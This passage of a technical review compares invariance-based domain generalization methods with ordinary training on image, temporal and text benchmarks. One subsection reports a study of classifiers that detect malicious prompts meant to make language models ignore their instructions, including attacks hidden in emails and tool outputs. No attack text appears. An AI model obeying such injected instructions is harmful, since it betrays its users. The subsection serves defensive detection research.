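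These conditions suit IRM well. Grunenwald and colleagues froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear layer on its 768 output features, so their model had far less capacity to satisfy the penalty by memorising than a fully trained ResNet. They also planted one shortcut at a time and varied it between two domains. If that shortcut behaves like a single feature, two domains are enough under the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Real text contains many shortcuts, which may not all vary between domains.

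Grunenwald and colleagues therefore also tested IRM on a correlation they had not planted, between gender and profession in short biographies, and on film texts in which actors' names act as the shortcut. IRM reduced reliance on shortcuts there too. But an actor's name can carry real information about a film, and with such features the result depended on carefully adjusting the penalty weight.

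## Benchmarks with all training domains available at once

Most comparisons of invariance methods with ERM use image datasets without a deliberately planted shortcut. The main test suite of this kind is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020 to compare methods under the same conditions. They found that well-tuned ERM matched the specialised methods. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree for the older invariance penalties. Some newer methods score a few points higher than ERM, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from invariance. Critics also question whether the datasets contain the kind of change that would make invariance useful.

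### DomainBed

The suite began with seven datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and each domain in Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home shows 65 kinds in four styles. Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations, and DomainNet covers six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings.

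For each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and set aside a fifth of each domain's images for choosing among them. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that their error bars would include chance variation from both the search and the training. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and four of the eight alternatives.

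| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out one training domain | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. The small leads in the last column are weak evidence about performance on natural images. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM averages 70.2 per cent over the three domains of Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5 per cent for ERM, but it is 1.8 points behind ERM on the other six datasets. MMD's leads in the last two columns also come entirely from Colored MNIST.

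ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, with 85.7 per cent against 84.5 on PACS and 67.5 against 65.5 on Office-Home. They suspect this is due to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They say competing methods might improve with the same techniques, so their result does not refute earlier work.

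Data augmentation also teaches invariance. The DomainBed recipe crops and flips images, shifts their colours and turns a tenth of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, because a model that sees the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. Ordinary training in this benchmark therefore already includes some invariance, based on a developer's guess about what will vary rather than on measured differences between domains. They switched augmentation off for the two digit datasets, because the right augmentation would by itself solve the problem being tested.

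### Scores from 2026

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) report recent DomainBed scores in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. They use ResNet-50 for the older methods and choose settings on the training domains, as in the first column above. Each cell in the next table gives the 2020 score first, then theirs.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
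|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 / 83.8 | 67.5 / 66.6 | 47.2 / 47.2 | 41.2 / 41.6 |
| IRM | 84.4 / 81.1 | 66.6 / 58.2 | 47.9 / 38.7 | 35.7 / 30.6 |
| MMD | 85.0 / 81.4 | 67.7 / 60.1 | 49.3 / 42.2 | 39.4 / 20.5 |
| DANN | 84.6 / 79.4 | 65.4 / 59.6 | 48.4 / 38.1 | 38.4 / 31.6 |
| CORAL | 86.0 / 83.5 | 68.6 / 66.0 | 46.4 / 43.8 | 41.8 / 39.2 |
| Fishr | – / 85.5 | – / 68.6 | – / 47.4 | – / 41.7 |

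ERM's average over these four datasets barely changed between the two papers, but IRM fell from 1.8 points behind ERM to 7.6, and MMD fell from level with ERM to almost nine points behind. Nguyen and colleagues describe the baselines as "reported or reproduced" but do not say which scores they copied and which they reran. The protocol is nominally the same, so weaker tuning or a different source for the numbers is a more likely explanation than a real decline. The 2020 scores are probably the fairer guide to these four penalties. In those scores, IRM is somewhat worse than ERM, mainly because of DomainNet, and CORAL and MMD are about equal to ERM.

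Fishr is the only invariance penalty in the table that beats ERM in 2026. It leads by one point on average, and nearly all of that comes from PACS and Office-Home. Fishr scores 85.5 per cent on PACS, below the 85.7 per cent that ERM reached in 2020, so its lead there depends on which ERM score one uses.

Results are somewhat better on data that combines several kinds of measurement. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a protocol like DomainBed's to video, sound, text and machine vibrations. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on action recognition, fault diagnosis in motors and sentiment analysis. They tried each method with its default settings and ten randomly chosen ones, selected among these using the training domains, and averaged the final scores over three runs.

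They call the gains over ERM marginal, which is accurate for sentiment analysis, where the best method leads by one point, but not for fault diagnosis, where MOOSA scores 78.2 per cent and ERM 69.9. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of signal from another, rather than penalising differences between domains. The method closest to DANN is JAT, which uses gradient reversal to make the domain hard to identify from the features of each signal and from their combination. JAT beat ERM's average accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all ten comparisons where models were trained on several domains and tested on a new one. That is more consistent than anything in DomainBed, although the ten comparisons reuse the same few datasets. But MOOSA did better than JAT in nine of the ten, and JAT's gain on fault diagnosis was only one point.

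### Tuning, test data and chance

The data used to choose settings can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 47.2 per cent when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on the training domains and 52.7 per cent when they used the test domain. This 5.5-point difference is more than twice the best alternative's lead over ERM on this dataset. A new method could therefore appear much better than ERM only because its settings were chosen on the test domain and ERM's were not.

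Choosing settings by their test scores raises the reported score even when all the settings are equally good. If their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of four is expected to exceed the true average by about 1.0 point, and the best of twenty by about 1.9.

The causal method in Behnam and Wang (2026), *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, is a current case. It considers three conditions on the representation $\Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the domain and $\perp$ means "is independent of":

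$$\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y,\qquad Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X),\qquad \Phi(X)\perp E.$$

The first asks for the same features within each class in every domain. The second is close to IRM's condition, and the third is the one that MMD and DANN pursue. Behnam and Wang argue that different causal structures call for different conditions, and that enforcing the wrong one throws away useful information. Their method therefore measures how far the representation violates each condition, calls the results $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, and adds the penalty

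$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{-\beta V_k}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, this penalty is close to the smallest of the three violations, so the model only has to satisfy the condition that is easiest to meet. This is a risk in Colored MNIST, where a representation of colour alone already meets the third condition, so the penalty would not discourage it. On PACS, the method favoured the second condition when photographs or cartoons were the hidden domain and the first when paintings or sketches were. A statistical test rejected all three conditions as exact descriptions of the data in every case.

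Behnam and Wang's method gained 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home over the best of four baselines, which included ERM, IRM and V-REx. But, as they state, they chose the penalty weight from four values by accuracy in the test domain. ERM has no penalty weight to choose. Picking the best of four results by chance would probably not explain all of the 4.2-point gain on VLCS, but using the test data may also have helped them find a weight that suited the test domain.

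Running each method only a few times adds to the uncertainty. If each method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods run three times each has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.8 points. Each method would need eight runs for a one-point lead to be twice its standard error. Nguyen and colleagues averaged three runs for their 2026 scores, and on Terra Incognita the runs of Fishr varied by 1.6 points, eight times its lead over ERM.

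### Backbones and architecture

Most image models start from a backbone, a network that has learned general features from a large collection such as ImageNet. Changing the backbone can have a larger effect than adding an invariance penalty. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a slightly smaller transformer, ERM's average rose by 2.1 points, about twice Fishr's lead. The effect varied by dataset, with gains of 5.6 points on Office-Home and 5.7 on DomainNet and a loss of 5.2 on Terra Incognita. Comparing a new method on one backbone with ERM on another is therefore unreliable, and the error can favour either method.

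Their own method, MESSI, shows how to separate these effects. It adds six small expert networks to the backbone, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to each image's prediction. MESSI matches features of the same class between two domains mainly where the router sends both to the same expert. The reasoning is that matching every domain with every other can reduce what a representation can hold about the label. A representation that is exactly invariant across five domains is also invariant across any three of them, so adding domains never enlarges the set of representations that qualify and may shrink it. The most label information that any of them can hold therefore stays the same or falls.

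MESSI scores 90.9 per cent on PACS, compared with 86.2 for ERM on the same backbone without experts. ERM reaches 89.1 per cent on the full network with experts, so the added architecture accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points. Matching all pairs of domains on this network, as conventional invariance methods do, lowers accuracy by two points to 87.1 per cent, and matching randomly chosen pairs gives 87.0. Matching only the pairs chosen by the router gives 89.0 per cent without the terms that make routing decisive and balanced, and 90.9 with them, which is 1.8 points above ERM on the same network. The gain seems to need all the parts of the method. A training step takes twelve times as long as for ERM on ResNet-50.

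Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalty weight on one PACS split and measured how well a separate classifier could identify the training domain from the features of images in a given class.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy in identifying the domain | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

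With three training domains, random guessing would identify the right one a third of the time. Only the largest penalty weight made the features nearly invariant, and that model recognised objects little better than chance. The most accurate model's features still carried almost as much information about the domain as those of the model trained without a penalty. A small penalty may therefore help for a reason other than invariance, for instance by reducing overfitting to the training images.

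The gains Behnam and Wang report also depend on the backbone. In their main experiments they froze a ResNet-18 and trained only a small network on top of it. Freezing isolates the effect of the objective, but it keeps accuracy far below normal. In this setting ERM scores 62.2 per cent on PACS and 37.6 per cent on its sketches. Nguyen and colleagues report 77.1 per cent on sketches for a fully trained ResNet-50. A penalty that helps a small network make better use of fixed features may not help when the features are trained too.

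Behnam and Wang tested this on one split, with photographs as the hidden domain and three runs per method. When they trained the whole network, their method scored 95.0 per cent, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. Their method had led by only 0.8 points on photographs with a frozen backbone, and that lead disappeared. They point out that photographs resemble ImageNet, so the backbone is already close to its limit there. The same test on sketches, where their method leads by 2.9 points with a frozen backbone, would have been far more informative.

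### When pretraining has already covered the unseen domain

Even if a benchmark excludes sketches from its training data, the backbone may have been pretrained on them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, although the test domain is supposed to be unseen. The problem grew with models such as CLIP, which is trained on images and captions from across the web and can classify images without further training by comparing them with the class names.

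In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by combining how unfamiliar its images and class names were. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for class names alone and −0.10 for images alone. Much of the difficulty therefore came from unfamiliar classes, which is a different problem from recognising the same classes at a new hospital.

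Son and colleagues also trained CLIP to unlearn some of its domains. They trained a small classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and used a gradient reversal layer to train CLIP to make that classifier fail. CLIP also continued to train on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell to 45.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for a copy trained only on the captioned images. On the 33 test datasets, which do not include DomainNet, average accuracy fell from 49.7 to 45.5 per cent. They take such losses as a sign that existing methods rely on earlier exposure to similar domains. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also fell, from 52.0 to 48.8 per cent, so some of the loss was probably due to general damage to the model.

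They then trained the altered model on ImageNet in several ways and tested it again on the 33 datasets. It averaged 43.6 per cent with ordinary training and 42.5 with DANN, both below the 45.5 per cent it had scored before this training. Adding the captioned images raised the averages to 49.0 per cent for ordinary training and 47.5 for DANN. Son and colleagues suggest that making the whole image encoder ignore domains destroys detailed features that CLIP had learned from many kinds of image. If so, invariance causes a kind of forgetting even when no second domain follows the first.

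Their alternative, CLIP-DCA, keeps domain information in the encoder and tries to exclude it only from the final classification. One output learns to recognise an image's style, another learns its class, and a penalty reduces the correlation between them. Because ImageNet has no labelled domains, Son and colleagues generated 4,096 pictures in 512 styles for this training. With the captioned images included, the full method averaged 52.1 per cent. Learning styles without the penalty gave 49.1 per cent, almost the same as ordinary training, and adding the penalty raised this to 50.8. Invariance therefore helped, but only in the last step of the model and with artificial domains instead of several real ones.

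Pretraining makes ERM's strong results harder to interpret. If the backbone can already recognise sketches, ERM only needs to preserve that ability, while a penalty that reshapes the features could damage it. A developer who will use the same backbone on similar images can still rely on the comparison, but it is a poor guide for images that are rare on the web, such as tissue images from an unusual scanner.

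### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain probably does not affect an image's correct label. For example, a cartoon of a dog is still labelled as a dog. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that ERM does well on popular benchmarks because the changes between domains rarely make a shortcut harmful, so the benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing shortcuts.

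Their main evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers test many models on both the training domains and an unseen one, the models that do better on the first usually do better on the second, and the points lie close to a rising line. Simple arithmetic shows why a harmful shortcut should break this pattern. Suppose shape is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere, while colour is right 85 per cent of the time in training and a share $c$ of the time in the unseen domain. A model that follows colour on a share $s$ of images and shape on the rest has the accuracies

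$$A_{\text{train}}=0.75+0.10\,s,\qquad A_{\text{unseen}}=0.75+(c-0.75)\,s.$$

If $c$ is 0.80, relying more on colour raises both accuracies, so the line slopes upwards. If $c$ is 0.60, a model that switches from shape to colour gains ten points in training and loses fifteen in the unseen domain, so the line slopes downwards. For a downward slope, as in Li's model, the shortcut only has to become less reliable than the invariant feature; it does not have to reverse. Salaudeen et al. give a similar condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, under which the shortcut must reverse in the unseen domain or become a sufficiently weak signal.

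*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Its audit of leading datasets found that most still display accuracy on the line. If the audit is right, a tie between IRM and ERM on such a dataset is not evidence for or against IRM's ability to remove harmful shortcuts.

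A rising line can also appear when a shortcut does harm, because models differ in skill as well as in how much they rely on shortcuts. Suppose two models both follow colour on a tenth of images, and colour is right only 10 per cent of the time in the unseen domain. One model reads shape correctly 70 per cent of the time and scores 71.5 per cent in training and 64 per cent in the unseen domain. The other reads shape correctly 75 per cent of the time and scores 76 and 68.5 per cent. The second model scores higher in both domains, although the shortcut makes each model 7.5 points less accurate in the unseen domain than in training. Whether the line rises therefore depends partly on which models researchers include.

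The direction of the line also depends on how the models are trained. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), experiments on digits and on satellite images with a feature tied to the domain produced a rising line when the training labels were clean and a falling one when many were wrong. For the satellite images, stopping training before the models memorised the wrong labels restored the rising line. The same change of domain can therefore look harmless for one group of models and harmful for another.

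Averages over a whole test set may also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, which searches a benchmark's test images for groups on which models with higher accuracy in training are no longer more accurate in the unseen domain. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search through thousands of images could find some by chance, but the images in these groups had a recognisable theme, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These results soften the original objection, since the existing datasets may contain useful tests of invariance. They also weaken the case for ERM, because a good average can include a group of images on which the most accurate models in training do worst.

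Zhang et al. (2023), in *NICO++*, measured two kinds of difference between domains: covariate shift, a change in the images, and concept shift, a change in how images relate to labels. Of the datasets they compared, their own had the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, which they present as an advantage. Low concept shift does not by itself exclude harmful shortcuts. For example, dogs can appear on grass in one domain and on snow in another, even if the correct label for each picture stays the same.

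How serious the objection is depends on the domain shift a developer expects. If future domains will differ as photographs differ from paintings, a benchmark without harmful shortcuts is realistic, and its results favour well-tuned ERM or one of the few methods that beat it under equal conditions. A developer who expects a shortcut to fail needs a different test. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. The 2025 paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change the relation between a shortcut and the label without a researcher choosing the size of the change.

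## Tests on naturally shifting data

Researchers who plant a shortcut in a dataset control how far it reverses in the test data, but they have no such control over natural shifts. These occur when fashions and hospital practice change over the years, when separate teams collect separate datasets, or when an oil well passes through new rock. Ordinary training is again hard to beat on such data. Some studies report gains from invariance, but the gains depend heavily on how the researchers defined a domain and what they compared their method with.

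### Training on the past, testing on the future

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains six tasks, drawn from five datasets, whose data are deliberately split only by date. Models train on data from before the split date and make predictions on data from after it. The last two columns of the table give ERM's performance on new examples from the training years and on examples from the later years. The figures are accuracies, except for mortality, where they are AUROC scores times 100.

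| Task | Training years | Test years | ERM, training years | ERM, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pupil in a US school yearbook photo | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
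| Category of a news article, from its headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research preprint, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The average drop is 11.5 points, which is larger than a typical split date would produce. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues ran ERM with several split dates and kept the one where its performance fell most. This also puts ERM at a slight disadvantage, because they were more likely to choose a date on which it happened to do badly.

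To check whether later examples were simply harder, the researchers also trained ERM on data from all years and tested it on the same later years. The score for mortality prediction rose from 72.9 to 91.0, and four other tasks improved too. Readmission fell from 61.3 to 57.2 per cent, so the drop in its score between earlier and later years may have little to do with a change over time. The published counts suggest that the model in this check trained on many of the later examples it was tested on, which makes the lower readmission score even more surprising.

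Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, nine of which appear in the next table. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO use domains. LISA blends pairs of examples that have the same label, and this version ignores domains. The last four are continual-learning methods, which train on the years in order. Fine-tuning does only that, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) also limit changes to weights that mattered for earlier years. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores 1,000 old examples and adjusts each update so that the model still does well on them. The scores are averages over the later years.

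| Method | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | News | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
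| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that no family of methods is consistently more robust than ERM. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO beat ERM in only four of 18 comparisons, three of them on mortality. Their lead on mortality is at most 5.1 points, but ERM's score there had a standard deviation of 9.0 over three runs. The evidence for cases where these methods do worse than ERM is stronger. On preprints, IRM scores ten points below ERM, and both scores varied by only about one point.

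The continual-learning methods beat ERM by more than four points on preprints but trail it by about ten on satellite images and mortality. Yao and colleagues point out that training year by year fits a model more closely to the most recent years, which helps when a field changes gradually. ERM may also have been undertrained on preprints, since its 6,000 updates of 64 titles each covered at most 38 per cent of the million titles available.

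They also write that the continual-learning methods do worse than the invariance methods on every task but Yearbook, and take this as a sign of the power of invariance. But in their table, all four continual-learning methods beat all four invariance methods on readmission and preprints.

### How years became domains

Invariance methods require data divided into domains. A stream of dated examples has no such divisions, so Yao and colleagues created domains with a sliding window. A window of $L$ years that moves one year at a time over $T$ years of data gives $T-L+1$ domains. For news, a two-year window over four training years gives three domains: 2012–13, 2013–14 and 2014–15.

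The windows overlap, so a headline from 2013 belongs to two domains. They also reduce the change that the penalty is meant to detect. If a word's link to a category weakens by the same amount each year, the first and last of the four years differ by three times that amount, but the first and last windows differ by only twice it. Yoshida and Slavakis found in simulations that IRM is weaker when domains are similar.

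The choice of time window matters as much as the choice of method. IRM's accuracy rose from 45.0 to 49.7 per cent on satellite images, but fell from 80.5 to 77.2 per cent on Yearbook, when separate windows replaced overlapping ones. Shortening the windows also helped IRM on satellite images and slightly hurt it on Yearbook. A developer can't know in advance which windows will work best on data from future years.

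Two other choices make the comparison less informative about invariance. Yao and colleagues list a penalty weight of 1 for IRM on every dataset, whereas Janetzky and colleagues search values up to 100,000 for one of their methods. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO also sample equally from every window regardless of its size, while ERM samples equally from all examples. Only 17 per cent of the satellite training images date from 2008 or earlier, so sampling windows equally probably gives these old images more weight, although the test images are all recent. The sampling, rather than the penalty, may explain some of IRM's nine-point deficit on the satellite data.

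A second way of testing imitates a developer who updates the model every year. After training up to year $i$, the model faces the next $K$ years, and the score is the average

$$\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K}R_{i,j},$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is, as before, the accuracy on period $j$ after training up to period $i$. Backward transfer uses the entries with $j$ before $i$, and this score uses those with $j$ after it. $K$ is ten years for Yearbook, six for satellite images and preprints, three for news, and one three-year block for the hospital tasks.

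Yao and colleagues report that most results agree with those for the single date. The invariance methods do better than the continual-learning methods on only three of the six tasks, the exceptions being satellite images, news and preprints. The comparison is also uneven, because the invariance methods had no limit on how much old data they could keep, while A-GEM, a continual-learning method, could store only 1,000 examples. Yao and colleagues think continual learning did poorly because most of its methods aim to preserve performance on past data, and this test measures only performance on future data.

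### Why cutting time into blocks can fail

Dividing time into short periods leaves few examples in each domain, but longer periods hide changes within them. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Continuous Invariance Learning* that this trade-off is one reason invariance methods fail on data with a continuous index such as time.

The trouble with fine divisions is noise. In the coloured digits, the shape model's error rate is 25 per cent in every domain, and the colour model's is 10 per cent in half of them and 20 per cent in the rest. With $m$ examples per domain, the variance of the measured error rates is on average about

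$$\text{shape: } \frac{0.1875}{m},\qquad \text{colour: } 0.0025+\frac{0.125}{m}.$$

With thousands of examples per domain, only the colour model's error varies noticeably between domains, and V-REx can penalise it. At $m=25$, the two models' variances are equal. At smaller $m$, the shape model's error appears to vary more than the colour model's, so V-REx wrongly penalises the shape model.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for V-REx. The total noise in the penalty grows with the square of the number of domains, while the total real difference between domains grows only linearly. With one example per domain and enough data overall, V-REx selects the shortcut with a probability of at least one quarter. In their proposition, this failure becomes a risk once the number of domains is on the order of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples. That looks too pessimistic, since the noise calculation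 in their proof sketch gives a threshold proportional to $n$, as does the example above.

They also tested the effect by splitting the two original domains into more and more parts while keeping the total at 50,000 coloured digits. With 1,024 domains, accuracy in the unseen domain was 51.7 per cent for V-REx and 50.4 per cent for IRMv1, both close to chance.

They offer an argument and experiments against coarse blocks, but no proof. Methods that treat blocks as unordered categories lose the information that 1950 is closer to 1951 than to 2000. Blocks also average out any changes within them. If a shortcut strengthens and weakens once in every block, its average strength is the same in all blocks, which leaves no difference for the penalty to correct. In their simulations, the best number of blocks ranged from 2 to 16, depending on the method and on how the shortcut varied.

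Their own method, continuous invariance learning (CIL), turns the comparison round. Instead of asking whether the features predict the label equally well at every time, it asks whether the label helps to predict the time once the features are known. One network $h$ predicts the time $t$ from the features alone and another, $g$, from the features and the label. The penalty is the difference between their errors:

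$$\mathbb E\big[(h(\Phi(x))-t)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2\big].$$

If the features are invariant, the label adds nothing and the difference is zero. The method needs many examples per class, which are usually available, but it doesn't need many per moment. The squared error also takes the order of time into account. But Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that the penalty detects only changes in the average time. A shortcut that is strong in the early and late years and equally weak in between can leave that average unchanged, so the penalty would miss it.

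On coloured digits with 1,000 time points, CIL reached 57.2 and 59.5 per cent accuracy for two patterns of change, compared with 13.5 and 16.1 for ERM and a ceiling of 75. It also outperformed ERM on three real-world datasets. The next table gives accuracy on the unseen range, with blocks as domains for IRM and V-REx.

| Task and unseen range | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price above average, houses built after 1950 | 73.9% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
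| Insurance fraud, customers aged 50 and over | 72.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Server load in Alipay's cloud, 10:00 to 15:00 | 57.4% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 71.3% |

Of the natural shifts here, the server data shows the clearest benefit from older invariance methods, about nine points. Lin and colleagues tested on those five hours because the load varies most then, so the shift is also severe. On the other two tasks, IRM and V-REx gained almost nothing from dividing the data into blocks.

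They also ran CIL on Yearbook and took the other methods' scores from *Wild-Time*. In the worst test year CIL scored 71.2 per cent, ERM 63.1, IRM 64.4 and plain fine-tuning 69.6. IRM's score varied by 4.4 points between runs, so CIL's lead over fine-tuning could easily be chance. Averaged over all test years, CIL scored 82.9 per cent, below LISA's 83.7. They report no other *Wild-Time* task, so we can't tell how CIL would do on preprints or satellite images, where the invariance penalties did worst.

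### Classifiers for malicious prompts

The same problem arises with language models, but across datasets rather than years. Developers train classifiers to recognise prompts that try to make a model ignore its instructions or give harmful help. They usually combine prompts from many public collections, shuffle them and set some aside for testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) instead held out one whole collection at a time. The test used 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, two of which Fomin merged. The classifier was linear and took a language model's internal activations as input.

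With data from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the data was shuffled and 0.912 on held-out collections, a gap of 8.4 points. Three other language models had gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap could be much larger for individual collections. On one that mixes attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5 per cent when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same collection and 69.1 per cent when it had not.

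Fomin then tried seven remedies. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on the held-out collections.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Removing 16 directions that identify the collection | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse size of their collection | −1.0 |
| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
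| DANN | +0.4 |
| Removing 22 features identified as shortcuts (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the methods comes close to closing the gap, although an exact comparison isn't possible because the gap is measured in AUROC and the changes in accuracy. The settings were only moderately tuned, and DANN's effect on individual collections ranged from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 9. Fomin did not test IRM, V-REx or CORAL, so the result is evidence against adversarial training and reweighting on this problem, but not for or against those other penalties.

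Fomin's explanation is that the signal for "this prompt is malicious" overlaps with the signal for "this prompt comes from collection X". A second linear classifier identified the right collection 89 per cent of the time from the same activations. Removing the 16 directions it relied on most lowered the malicious-prompt classifier's average accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. About 9 per cent of the malicious-prompt classifier's weight lay in those 16 directions, against 0.4 per cent expected by chance. The effect on some collections was much larger than the average. Removing the directions raised accuracy by 21 points on a collection of attacks hidden in emails and lowered it by 34 points on a collection of attacks hidden in the output of software tools.

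Fomin says this is consistent with an overlap but does not prove that the overlap causes the gap. Most of the classifier's weight lies outside the shared directions, and removing 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier barely changed its AUROC because other features compensated.

A simpler explanation for DANN's failure is the make-up of the data. Six of the 17 collections contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Feature matching forces errors when label proportions differ, as with the hospitals that had unequal tumour shares. If the features of a wholly malicious collection and a wholly harmless one matched exactly, the error rates on the two would add up to 100 per cent. But these one-sided collections do not explain the whole gap, which was 12.5 points on five collections that contain a real mixture.

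### The same reasoning problem in four fields

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) reports much better results for invariance, and the way its domains were built partly explains why. Cheng, Dai and Sun trained a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on worked solutions written by a larger one, GPT-4.5. The larger model first reduced each problem to its logical structure and then wrote it out four times, as a problem in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After filtering, 39,000 of these groups of four remained. Unlike the others in this section, these domains are artificial, though the test problems come from existing benchmarks.

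For each weight $d$, the method calculates the variance $V_d$ of the gradients from the four versions and multiplies the average gradient $\bar g_d$ by a mask:

$$\bar g_d\,\exp(-\tau V_d),\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

The method is similar to ANDMask but less strict. For gradients of +0.9 and −0.1, it lets through 88 per cent of the average, which ANDMask blocks. The model trains through small added matrices, so the method reconstructs the full gradient, masks it and compresses it again.

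The next table compares accuracy on the shifted test of ARB, a benchmark of graduate-level reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline that Cheng and colleagues call ERM | 65.1% |
| One field only | 65.8% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Best rival method (Pareto gradient surgery) | 73.2% |
| Four fields, gradients averaged without a mask | 75.1% |
| Four fields with a binary ANDMask | 77.3% |
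| Full method | 79.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report a gain of 14.3 points over ERM. They describe the ERM baseline as training on the same four-field data without using the groups, which is nearly the same procedure as averaging the gradients without a mask. Yet the unmasked version scored ten points higher than ERM, and the mask adds the other 4.3. The unmasked version also beats IRM, V-REx and the best rival, so most of the improvement seems to come from presenting each problem in several fields at once rather than from any invariance objective.

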